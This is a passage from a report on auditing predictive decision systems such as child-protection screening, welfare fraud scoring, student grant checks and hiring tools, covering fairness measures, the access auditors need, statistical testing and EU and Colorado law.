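The corrected data reversed another result. The tool had seemed 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but after the correction it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. An auditor should therefore check whether a finding holds under other reasonable choices of which cases to include.

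Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They are right that the comparison can't show whether introducing the tool made decisions more or less equal, but it does show what could happen if overworked staff stopped questioning the recommendations.

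Their own study compares decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. With the tool in place, the gap fell by 3.3 points. It dropped sharply in the first year and widened again later, although the reduction seems to have lasted among reports with the highest scores.

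In the corrected table, by contrast, the gap falls by only 0.7 points. The two studies' results may differ because Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports instead of children, start five years earlier and follow decisions for about a year longer. An auditor could make the tool look better or worse by choosing which period to study.

A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the tool from everything else that changed. To deal with this problem when studying removals to foster care, Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports of abuse as a control group, because state law required the county to investigate all of those anyway. They calculated

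effect on the gap = change in the gap for neglect reports − change in the gap for abuse reports

This is called a difference-in-differences design. The estimate suggests that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, or nearly half, but the result is significant only at the 10% level. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, from 24.8% to 20.2% of neglect reports involving Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% of those involving white children.

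These results are encouraging, but two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The county's published summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County DHS, 2023), also reports smaller racial differences, which it attributes to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

Neither side's figures show whether families can escape their records. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) criticises the tool for using criminal justice data, behavioural health data and facts that families can't change. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which worked on that audit, describes a related concern that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities (HRDAG, 2023). The county replies on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the tool supports professional judgement and that an ethical review found it appropriate.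 A worker's judgement may well protect a family from a bad score, but the family still can't improve the score.

### Amsterdam's bias returned in reverse

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its Smart Check software before using it on anyone. The software was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reconstructed the project in a 2025 investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

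The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was sex or ethnic background, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. An investigator could then demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants.

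The city's main measure was

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

It chose this measure to spread needless investigations evenly. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. A different measure, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, would have shown the model doing worse for Dutch applicants, at 40% compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

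The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant had needed investigation or a non-Western applicant had not. It tested the new version and, in summer 2023, piloted it on all incoming applications.

| Stage | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Women, and applicants with only Dutch nationality |
| First model, tested on past applications | Applicants without Dutch citizenship, or with a non-Western nationality |
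| Retrained model, tested on past applications | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western applicants |
| Retrained model, live pilot | Women (22% more often than men), and Dutch applicants |

Even in testing, the correction had the side effect of widening the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to fix.

The pilot also failed to meet the city's other aims. Investigations increased, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' investigations had been. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

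The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. It suited the training data, where more than half the cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the test period, and in a three-month pilot some of the difference could be due to chance. The city replaced the caseworkers completely during the pilot. If it had sent them a random half of the applications, it could have checked whether they also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch applicants that summer.

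The journalists never saw individual applicants' records. The city ran their tests and returned the totals, and it couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. However, the totals mostly agree with the city's internal reports and are unfavorable to the city. Unlike many deployers, Amsterdam had said in the Dutch government's algorithm register that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new approach was better for residents, and it stopped when it found that the approach wasn't.

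### Counting the burden of being flagged

A false positive rate measures how often a system wrongly flags people, but not what happens to them afterward. A flag might lead a clerk to glance at a file, or it might leave someone without rent money for six weeks. The Barcelona audit followed people through each stage of hiring, and an audit of a welfare system can follow them through each stage of an investigation.

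| Burden | What the auditor should record |
|---|---|
| Investigation | How many people staff investigated and cleared, and how many documents, interviews and home visits they demanded |
| Delay | Days from application to decision, and how many people gave up waiting |
| Lost payments | How much money the agency withheld, from whom and for how long, including money it later repaid |
| Appeals | How many people learned they could appeal, how many did, how many won and how long it took |

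The benefits agency in the earlier example flagged 1,100 people, of whom 120 were committing fraud and 980 were innocent. It investigated about eight innocent people for every case of fraud it caught. Suppose it also suspended payments to 300 of the innocent people for an average of five weeks, at £100 a week. It would have withheld £150,000 from them, or £1,250 for each case of fraud it caught. If it later repaid them all, its annual accounts might show no loss, even though those 300 people had gone weeks without the money.

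An auditor can measure how much delay the flag itself causes by using the same method as in Wisconsin. In Amsterdam, an auditor could have compared waiting times for applicants who scored just above 0.56 with those for applicants who scored just below it. Comparing all flagged applicants with the rest would be misleading, because flagged applications may be more complicated and take longer anyway.

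Appeal figures are easy to misread. Suppose the agency ends the benefits of 200 people, and 80 of these decisions are wrong. Forty people appeal and 24 win. The agency could say that 88% of its decisions stood, and a campaigner could say that 60% of appeals succeeded. The error rate is 40%. The agency is counting every decision that wasn't appealed as correct, while the campaigner's figure covers only people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than the rest.

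A better estimate requires someone independent to review a random sample of the 160 decisions that nobody appealed. In this example, 56 of them are wrong, so a sample of 50 should include about 17 or 18 wrong ones. The auditor would then estimate that about 35% of the 160 decisions, or roughly 56, are wrong, and add the 24 successful appeals to get close to the true total.

The same approach works outside welfare. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (UK Parliament Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) reports evidence of AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and of others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. An auditor could record how each profile changed a prisoner's security level, privileges and access to courses, and for how long. For workers, the record would include suspensions,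 lost shifts and disciplinary hearings that found no misconduct.

The committee also found that people often don't know an AI system is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators leave some without redress. So a system may draw no appeals because nobody knows how to challenge it. Before treating a low number of appeals as a good sign, the auditor should find out whether people received a notice they could understand.

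### Asking the people affected

Records contain only what an institution chose to write down. People who have been through the process can tell an auditor about problems the records leave out, such as a form they couldn't complete on a phone or an interview they missed because the letter went to an old address.

**Complaints.** The auditor reads complaints, sorts them by problem and looks for patterns, such as many people reporting the same wrong record. Complaints are easy to collect because they already exist. But they come from people who know about the system, have time to write and aren't afraid of the office that pays them. Complaints can also get lost. Most of the test calls about hiring tools to New York's complaint line never reached the department responsible.

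Interviews can explain why something went wrong. They should include people who gave up partway through the process, who are missing from lists of completed cases, and frontline staff, who often know when a score is unreliable.

In **data donation**, people request their own records, or save the messages they receive, and give copies to researchers. Dana could donate her rejection emails, with their times and the employers' names. If enough applicants did this, an auditor could see whether every employer that used a particular tool was rejecting the same people, which no single employer's data would show. Donated records are very personal, so the auditor has to explain how they will be used and remove identifying details.

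In a participatory audit, the people affected help decide what counts as a failure. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine for Wikipedia articles. The method and its problems would be similar for a hiring or welfare tool, even though a search engine doesn't make decisions about people.

The participants compared a simple keyword search with a more advanced language model. For the query "famous doctor", the language model scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of how well a search engine ranks relevant results first, while the keyword search scored 0.09. The measure did not capture other problems that participants raised, including effects on what people learn and how results represent different groups. Participants also wanted to see which documents the engine searched and to be able to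 challenge its results.

Participants had come to trust the more convincing model, so they also failed to notice that the researchers had manipulated one of the rankings. A group of welfare recipients might similarly overlook errors in a system that usually gives sensible answers. Participants can identify problems that experts haven't thought of, but the auditor still has to run the technical tests.

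Participants may also differ from the people a system affects most. Rezk and colleagues recruited through posters and mailing lists on a university campus, and 17 of the 21 participants were under 35. They selected volunteers to get a better mix, but only people who had seen the invitation could volunteer. Recruiting through advice centres, translating the invitation and paying for travel and childcare would help a welfare audit reach more of the people affected, but those who fear losing their benefits may still stay away.

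An auditor shouldn't use complaints from volunteers to estimate how common a problem is. If 30 of 40 complaints mention lost documents, it doesn't follow that lost documents cause 75% of the harm. But the auditor can use the complaints to decide what to look for, and then check 300 cases chosen at random. If documents went missing in 15 of them, the rate is about 5%, and probably between 3% and 8%.

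An institution can also consult people and then proceed despite their objections. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients about Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, they sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot. An audit report should therefore list what participants objected to, what the institution changed in response, and why it rejected the rest.

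## What access do auditors need?

The harms an auditor can find depend on the evidence they can examine. An auditor who can only submit applications to a hiring tool and read the results can find out whether it penalises a particular browser, but not whether its scores predict good work or whether recruiters consider them. For most predictive systems, records of real decisions and their outcomes are more useful than the code.

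### Kinds of access

A published summary, such as one of New York's bias audits, gives totals that somebody else has calculated. Readers can spot a large gap between groups and check the arithmetic, but they have to trust the data.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes four kinds of access that auditors can have. Black-box access lets them only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them examine and modify the model's internals, such as the weight it gives each input, while grey-box access covers only some of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, documents, internal test results and details of how an organisation uses the system.

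Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the finished model. They compare this to crash-testing a car, and full access to the model's weights to both crash-testing the car and inspecting every part. Training data can provide a useful warning, for example if it contains very few people from some group. But it can't show how the model in use behaves, because the same data can produce many models that behave differently.

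Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased, and an auditor who sees only outputs can't trace a fault to its source. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post by a professional auditor on mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, replies that tracing faults isn't an auditor's job. An audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and engineers should then work out why. Someone paid to do both would have a reason to look for problems they could fix.

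The two sides disagree less than it seems. The auditor in the post works from all the available historical data on how a system treated real people, which is much more than Casper and colleagues mean by black-box access. Such data can be enough, as it was for the researchers who found racial bias in the American healthcare tool without needing its code.

The case for white-box access is strongest for large models like those behind chatbots, which may have hidden abilities that ordinary tests miss. Many predictive systems are far simpler. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes their audit of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company whose model had 64 inputs and needed no special tools to interpret.

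The table shows the least access that would normally reveal each kind of harm.

| Harm | Least access that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The system selects one group less often | Accurate totals by group |
| An irrelevant detail, such as a browser, changes the decision | Black-box queries |
| Scores are inaccurate, for everyone or for one group | Scores linked to later outcomes |
| The target variable is a poor substitute for the real goal | Documents that name the target, and a separate measure of the goal |
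| Nothing within a person's control would change the decision | The model's internals, for proof (black-box queries can only suggest it) |
| An equally accurate model would have decided differently | Training data and methods, so that the auditor can retrain the model |
| Many employers reject the same person | Logs from several employers, linked by applicant |
| Staff widen a gap, or treat flagged people harshly | Logs of every stage, case files and interviews |
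| The data leaves people out | An outside source, such as population records |

Auditors need the model's internals or training data to detect only two of these harms. Detecting several of them takes records that the vendor may not have, such as what staff did with a score, so an auditor usually needs access to the deployer as well.

### How many queries are enough?

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first assumes either that the system meets a requirement or that it doesn't, and rejects that assumption only if the evidence would be very unlikely under it.

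Suppose a regulator requires that switching browsers change a hiring tool's decision for fewer than 1% of applicants. An auditor takes a random sample of real applications, submits each one from two browsers and counts how many decisions change. The auditor can err by passing a tool that breaks the limit or by failing one that meets it.

Suppose the regulator presumes that the tool breaks the limit until the evidence shows otherwise, and accepts a 5% risk of passing a bad tool. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no changes in n applications is 0.99ⁿ. The auditor therefore needs

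0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest sample that satisfies this is 299 applications, and the tool passes only if there are no changes. But a good tool, with a true rate of 0.2%, would show at least one change and fail 45% of the time. If the auditor allows up to two changes, keeping the risk at 5% requires 628 applications, but the same good tool passes 87% of the time.

Now suppose the regulator presumes that the tool complies, and accepts a 5% risk of failing a tool that is right at the limit. With the same 628 applications, the auditor would need at least 12 changes to fail it. If the auditor sees 3 to 11 changes, the tool fails under the first presumption and passes under the second.

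A regulator therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify whether auditors should presume compliance or a violation. If auditors presume compliance, employers have a reason to supply as little data as they can, because a small sample rarely proves a violation. A test also can't confirm the presumption it started from, so a gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove fairness.

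The makeup of the sample matters as much as its size. An auditor with only black-box access has to invent the applications, and the results for invented applicants may differ from those for real ones. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a compliant tool, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

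An auditor needs to know who belongs to each group to compare them, and the simplest way to find out is to ask people. pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of the people who played its games completed an optional survey about gender and race. The company had checked for bias in who answered by comparing its data with four clients' records on about 40,000 people. Applicants were more willing to give these details to pymetrics than to the employer. This is reassuring, but people who give them to neither may still differ from those who do.

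Some auditors instead guess people's race or origin from their names and addresses, a practice New York's rules forbid. Wrong guesses tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a system flags 30% of one group and 15% of another group of the same size, and the auditor puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The first group's rate then appears to be 27% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15%) and the second group's 18%, so the first group seems to be flagged 1.5 times as often as the second, rather than twice as often. Guessing can also exaggerate a gap if the system treats the people whose names are easiest to classify worst.

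In a third method, a statistics office links the system's records to official data on the same people and gives the auditor only the totals. The Dutch government used this method to investigate its checks on student grants.

### What Dutch statistics revealed about student grants

Dutch students could receive a larger grant if they lived away from their parents. The education agency, DUO, looked for students who claimed this grant while still living with them. From 2012 to 2023, it gave students a risk score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Staff worked through the ranked lists and chose whom to investigate.

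Journalists noticed that the students caught by DUO's fraud investigators mostly had a migration background. DUO couldn't confirm this from its own files because it didn't record students' cultural background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background*. Early inquiries relied on surnames and estimates. The consultancy PwC analysed migration statistics by postcode, but could not determine with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way.

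DUO then asked Statistics Netherlands for totals by country of birth and origin, covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO had brought in, used these totals to follow students through each stage. The table compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin in 2014.

| Stage | How many times as often it happened to students with a non-European background |
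|---|---|
| The algorithm rated the student high-risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the education minister told parliament the bias seemed more pronounced than earlier inquiries had suggested. An audit of the algorithm alone would have found only the smaller part of this bias. Even among students whom the algorithm had rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Work instructions, such as a rule against visiting student houses, may have contributed, but the audit did not investigate the cause.

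Full access to the model would not have revealed any of this, because its three inputs looked neutral. The documents behind the model were more informative. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based the risk factors on "experience and common sense", without objective justification.

DUO had also checked some students at random, but too few to show whether actual misuse differed between groups. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

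### Is it worth collecting data on ethnicity?

People have good reasons not to want an employer or a benefits agency to hold a list of everyone's ethnicity. It could leak, or officials could later use it for something else. European data protection law restricts the collection of such data for this reason. But without that data, the disparity in student grants went unnoticed for more than ten years.

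Data linkage resolves most of the objection. Statistics Netherlands rounded its figures to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned any student's background. Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry to parliament, describes a more general tool that government researchers built in 2025 with the statistics office and the benefits agency UWV. The tool links UWV's records to personal data such as migration background without letting UWV see that data. It also measures disparities that staff cause. The ministry is studying how to make it available across government.

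The method's rounding and suppression can hide what happens to small groups. The Dutch categories also depend on where students and their parents were born, so the grandchildren of migrants count as Dutch. Many private deployers have no statistics office able and willing to link their records. For them, a voluntary survey is probably the best option, if the people who make the decisions can't access the answers.

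Another approach uses no demographic data. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used software to sort about 215,000 of the grant recipients into three clusters that the algorithm treated differently. The algorithm had rated 50% of students in the worst-treated cluster high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Students in the worst-treated cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Holstege and colleagues then used the official totals to estimate that 41% of these students had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other clusters.

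This can show an auditor where to look, but the software formed the clusters from the same three facts that the algorithm used, so the clusters partly reproduced the algorithm's rules. The auditors still needed the statistics office to find out who was in each cluster.

### Code without outcomes, and outcomes without code

The pymetrics audit shows that an audit can leave out a lot even when a company willingly gives extensive access. Northeastern University and pymetrics agreed the terms in a contract in March 2020, and Wilson and colleagues did the work that summer. The company gave them internal manuals, source code and eight of the files in which its data scientists build models. One file was a blank template, six came from recent clients, and the last came with the data behind a finished model.

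Pymetrics's code correctly tested models against the four-fifths rule and did not use race or gender as inputs. When the auditors supplied distorted training data, they couldn't get a biased model past the tests. But they found that the software let a data scientist release a model without running the tests. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable.

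Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the agreed scope of the audit excluded some of the most important questions: whether the games measure anything that matters in a job, whether the four-fifths rule was the right standard, and how the company rechecked models already in use. This scope limited the audit more than a lack of access did.

Critics saw a conflict of interest in pymetrics paying for the study, which the auditors had tried to limit. Pymetrics paid the university a grant before the auditors delivered their findings, so the company couldn't make payment depend on the result. The auditors published the contract and the budget. They could also publish unfavourable findings, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them.

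These terms stop a company from withholding payment because the findings are unfavorable, but an auditor can still hope to be hired again. Four of the paper's eight co-authors were from pymetrics. The paper states that they did not alter the methods or results, but readers have to trust that statement.

The pymetrics auditors could examine the code but had no data on later outcomes. The auditor of Barcelona's job-matching service had outcome data but couldn't see the vendor's matching rules, and so couldn't separate the platform's effect from the analysts' choices.

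### Checking the evidence

A company that chooses what the auditor sees can make a system look fairer than it is. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, in auditing pymetrics, that the company was acting in good faith. The company chose the client files, five of them at random. But the auditors watched one of its data scientists build and release a model, to confirm that the process matched the code they had examined.

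Auditors rely less on the deployer's good faith if they draw the sample themselves. The deployer gives them a complete list of decisions, and they check its length against a separate count, such as the number of applications received or payments made. They then choose cases from the list at random.

The deployer should also log each real decision when it happens, including the inputs, the score, the model version and what staff did next. If the vendor keeps an unaltered copy of every version, the auditor can rerun logged cases on the version that scored them and compare the scores. If 200 randomly chosen cases all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all logged scores would fail to match. Keeping every version also lets the auditor tell which results belong to which model if the vendor retrains it halfway through an audit.

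Access to logs doesn't help if the logs are false, so the law should penalise companies that give auditors false or incomplete records. The penalty has to be larger than what a company could expect to gain by hiding a bad result.

### Trade secrets and security

Vendors object that auditors could leak their code or data. A competitor might copy a leaked model, and people might learn how to evade a fraud detector. The data also contains private information about people.

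These are real risks, but they are mostly reasons not to publish a system, and an auditor can examine one without publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze the model remotely without being able to copy it, or in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts and face penalties if they misuse them. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

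The pymetrics audit used several of these protections. The auditors worked only on a virtual computer the company had set up, and the data contained no names. They had to keep the code, data and manuals confidential, but not their conclusions. Confidentiality duties should be this narrow, because duties that also cover the findings protect the company's reputation as well as its secrets.

Tiered access reduces the risk further. Every auditor would get black-box access, logs and outcomes, and would see the model's internals or training data only when a question required them. This suits most systems, because auditors can find most harms from the logs and outcomes, which contain few trade secrets.

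But a regulator shouldn't wait for the logs to show a problem before allowing deeper access. Logs record only the model's own decisions, and auditors can't tell whether a decision was arbitrary without knowing what an equally accurate model would have decided. Where a mistake could lead to someone losing their liberty or their children, auditors should be able to retrain the model from the start. Companies will sometimes have legitimate objections to a request. Casper and colleagues propose a process for companies to raise these objections and for someone else to rule on them, so that companies don't decide for themselves what to withhold.

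## What do current laws require?

Few laws give an auditor the access described above, and most of those compared here don't require an auditor. New York City requires independent audits of some hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act requires much broader testing but lets most vendors assess themselves, and its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made companies check for discrimination every year. The state never enforced it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a law about notices, corrections and appeals.

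### Which systems the AI Act covers

A predictive system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. First, it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, admitting students, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, or deciding who gets public benefits. Annex III also covers some uses in policing, migration and the courts. Second, the system may be part of a product that an outside body already has to check for safety, such as a medical device. A hospital's sepsis alert could qualify this way.

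The Act also bans a few predictive uses. Since February 2025, nobody may use an AI system to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on a profile of that person.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The vendor judges this itself, documents its judgement and registers the system in an EU database. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, according to the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. Dana's hiring tool would therefore be high-risk however little weight her recruiter gave the score, whereas in New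 York the employer could decide that the same tool fell outside the law.

### What the vendor has to test

The vendor must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. In this process, the vendor identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them through design, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, the vendor must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

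The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The vendor has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A regulator or court would have to decide whether a hiring tool that ranks applicants only slightly better than chance meets that standard.

The Act's rules on data come closer to addressing the problems that selection rates miss. The vendor must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and check that its data suits the people and places the system is for. It must also address its assumptions about what the data is "supposed to measure and represent". This rule would have made the vendor of the American healthcare tool address its use of cost as a substitute for illness. But the Act doesn't require vendors to check a target variable against a second measure of the real goal, which is how researchers found the bias in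 that tool.

Vendors certify their own compliance for nearly all Annex III systems, including those for hiring, credit, benefits, education and policing. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The European Commission can later extend this requirement to the others if self-assessment works badly and there are enough qualified assessors.

A vendor's tests also can't show how the deployer's staff will use the system. In the Dutch student grant case, staff made the algorithm's disparity much wider. The vendor has to design the system so that people can oversee it and avoid relying on it too much, but somebody still has to check whether they do.

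### What the deployer has to do

The EU AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how they will use the system, whom it could affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Deployers must send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

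This duty applies to public bodies (such as a benefits agency), private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers, including Dana's, are exempt. The required assessment is a forecast, so a deployer can complete it without measuring any outcomes.

After launch, the vendor must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, a process called post-market monitoring. Much of this data has to come from deployers, which must monitor the system themselves and report serious problems. If a system's use leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the vendor generally has to report it as a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

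The rule on logs could undermine this monitoring. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, but only for a minimum of six months. Dana's tool predicts whether someone will still be in the job after a year, so an employer that kept logs for the minimum period would delete them before it could check any of the predictions.

### What regulators can inspect

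Market surveillance authorities can get full access to a vendor's system documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and have either exhausted the tests they can run using the data and documents or found those tests insufficient.

The special access rule covers the data a vendor used to develop the system, but not the deployer's records of what happened to people. An authority that wants those records has to rely on its general powers under product-safety law and on deployers' duty to cooperate.

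Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Under the 2026 amendments, they make their requests through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. If the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

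The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it may appoint independent auditors to help. Large AI developers that sell their own hiring tools could therefore face closer scrutiny than the small vendors in most of this report's examples.

These requirements do not make test results public. Authorities must protect trade secrets, and the public can see only what vendors and public bodies enter in the EU database. Deployers have to tell people when a high-risk system is involved, so a rejected applicant could learn that one was used, but not how accurate the vendor found it to be.

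### A start date 16 months later

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies sold later, because it depends on when the vendor sold the first one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but there is no such deadline for private employers and banks.

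Suppose two vendors sell identical hiring tools. One makes its first sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second must meet all the requirements described above, while the first can keep selling its tool indefinitely without meeting any of them, as long as the design stays the same. Retraining a model on new data may count as a significant change. If it does, vendors will have a reason to avoid retraining old models, even when their accuracy is falling.

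The original Act also spared existing systems, but the delay gives vendors 16 more months to qualify.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

One amendment to the AI Act, Article 4a, makes auditing easier. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Act let vendors of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to vendors and deployers of other AI systems. It already applies, so that companies can prepare.

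The company may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary to correct the bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also limit who can see the data, record why it needed the data, and delete it after correcting the bias.

It also may not let "other parties" access the data. Read literally, this could stop an employer from sharing data on applicants' ethnicity with an outside auditor. The auditor might have to send its analysis code to the employer and receive only the totals, as the Dutch auditors did with Statistics Netherlands. That protects applicants' privacy, but the auditor would need another way to check that the employer ran the code on the right records.

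Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but explicitly doesn't oblige them to, so an employer that would rather not know about bias can still decline to collect the data.

### Who decides what counts as fair?

The Act requires vendors to detect and reduce bias but doesn't specify how much is acceptable or which measure to use. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details. The European standards bodies are drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283.

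Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a system passes. The hiring tool in the first worked example would pass a test of equal error rates but fail the four-fifths rule.

Many legal scholars think a standards committee should not be the one to choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates. The choice determines who is harmed by a system's mistakes, and engineers have no special authority to make it. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, where companies have far more influence than the people the systems affect.

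The best argument for setting a fairness measure in a standard is that vendors need something they can test before they sell a product. Parliament could not have written a suitable measure for every use, from school admissions to credit scoring. A standard could instead require each vendor to choose and justify its own measure, but letting vendors decide what is fair is hardly more democratic than letting the standard decide.

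As a safeguard, the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. The presumption is also limited to the Act's own requirements, so a rejected applicant can still bring an indirect discrimination claim against an employer whose software follows the standard. The dispute would matter less if the standard specified exactly how vendors should measure and report several kinds of gap, and left courts to decide which gaps are unlawful.

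### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, was the closest any American state came to a general duty to check predictive systems for discrimination. It would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have had to:

- run a risk management programme;
- assess each high-risk system's impact every year and after any substantial change;
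- review each system annually to make sure it wasn't causing discrimination;
- report any discrimination they found to the state's Attorney General, who could also demand to see their assessments.

The companies would have done this work themselves, so these would not have been independent audits. But they would have had to look for discrimination and record the result.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains none of these duties. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It covers a system whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law doesn't cover bail or sentencing. It also excludes fraud prevention and exempts hospitals from most of its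 duties, except when they act as employers.

Suppose Dana applies for her job in Colorado. The employer must tell her that it uses the tool. If the employer rejects her, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the tool played. She can ask for the tool's name and version and the kinds of data it used. She can correct a wrong date in her work history, but not the score of 0.58, because the right to correction doesn't extend to predictions. She can also ask the employer to have a trained person with the authority to overrule the decision reconsider it, but the employer has to do this only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 10,000 people a year may argue that it isn't commercially reasonable to review every rejection.

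Vendors must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of data they trained it on. Vendors and deployers must both keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they followed this law. The law doesn't require anyone to measure outcomes by group, so the records need not include such measurements.

The Attorney General must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, and may add examples of what it means for a system to influence a decision. The rules could make the explanations much more useful, for instance by requiring employers to disclose the threshold. They are unlikely to bring back testing, because the law has no testing duty for them to clarify.

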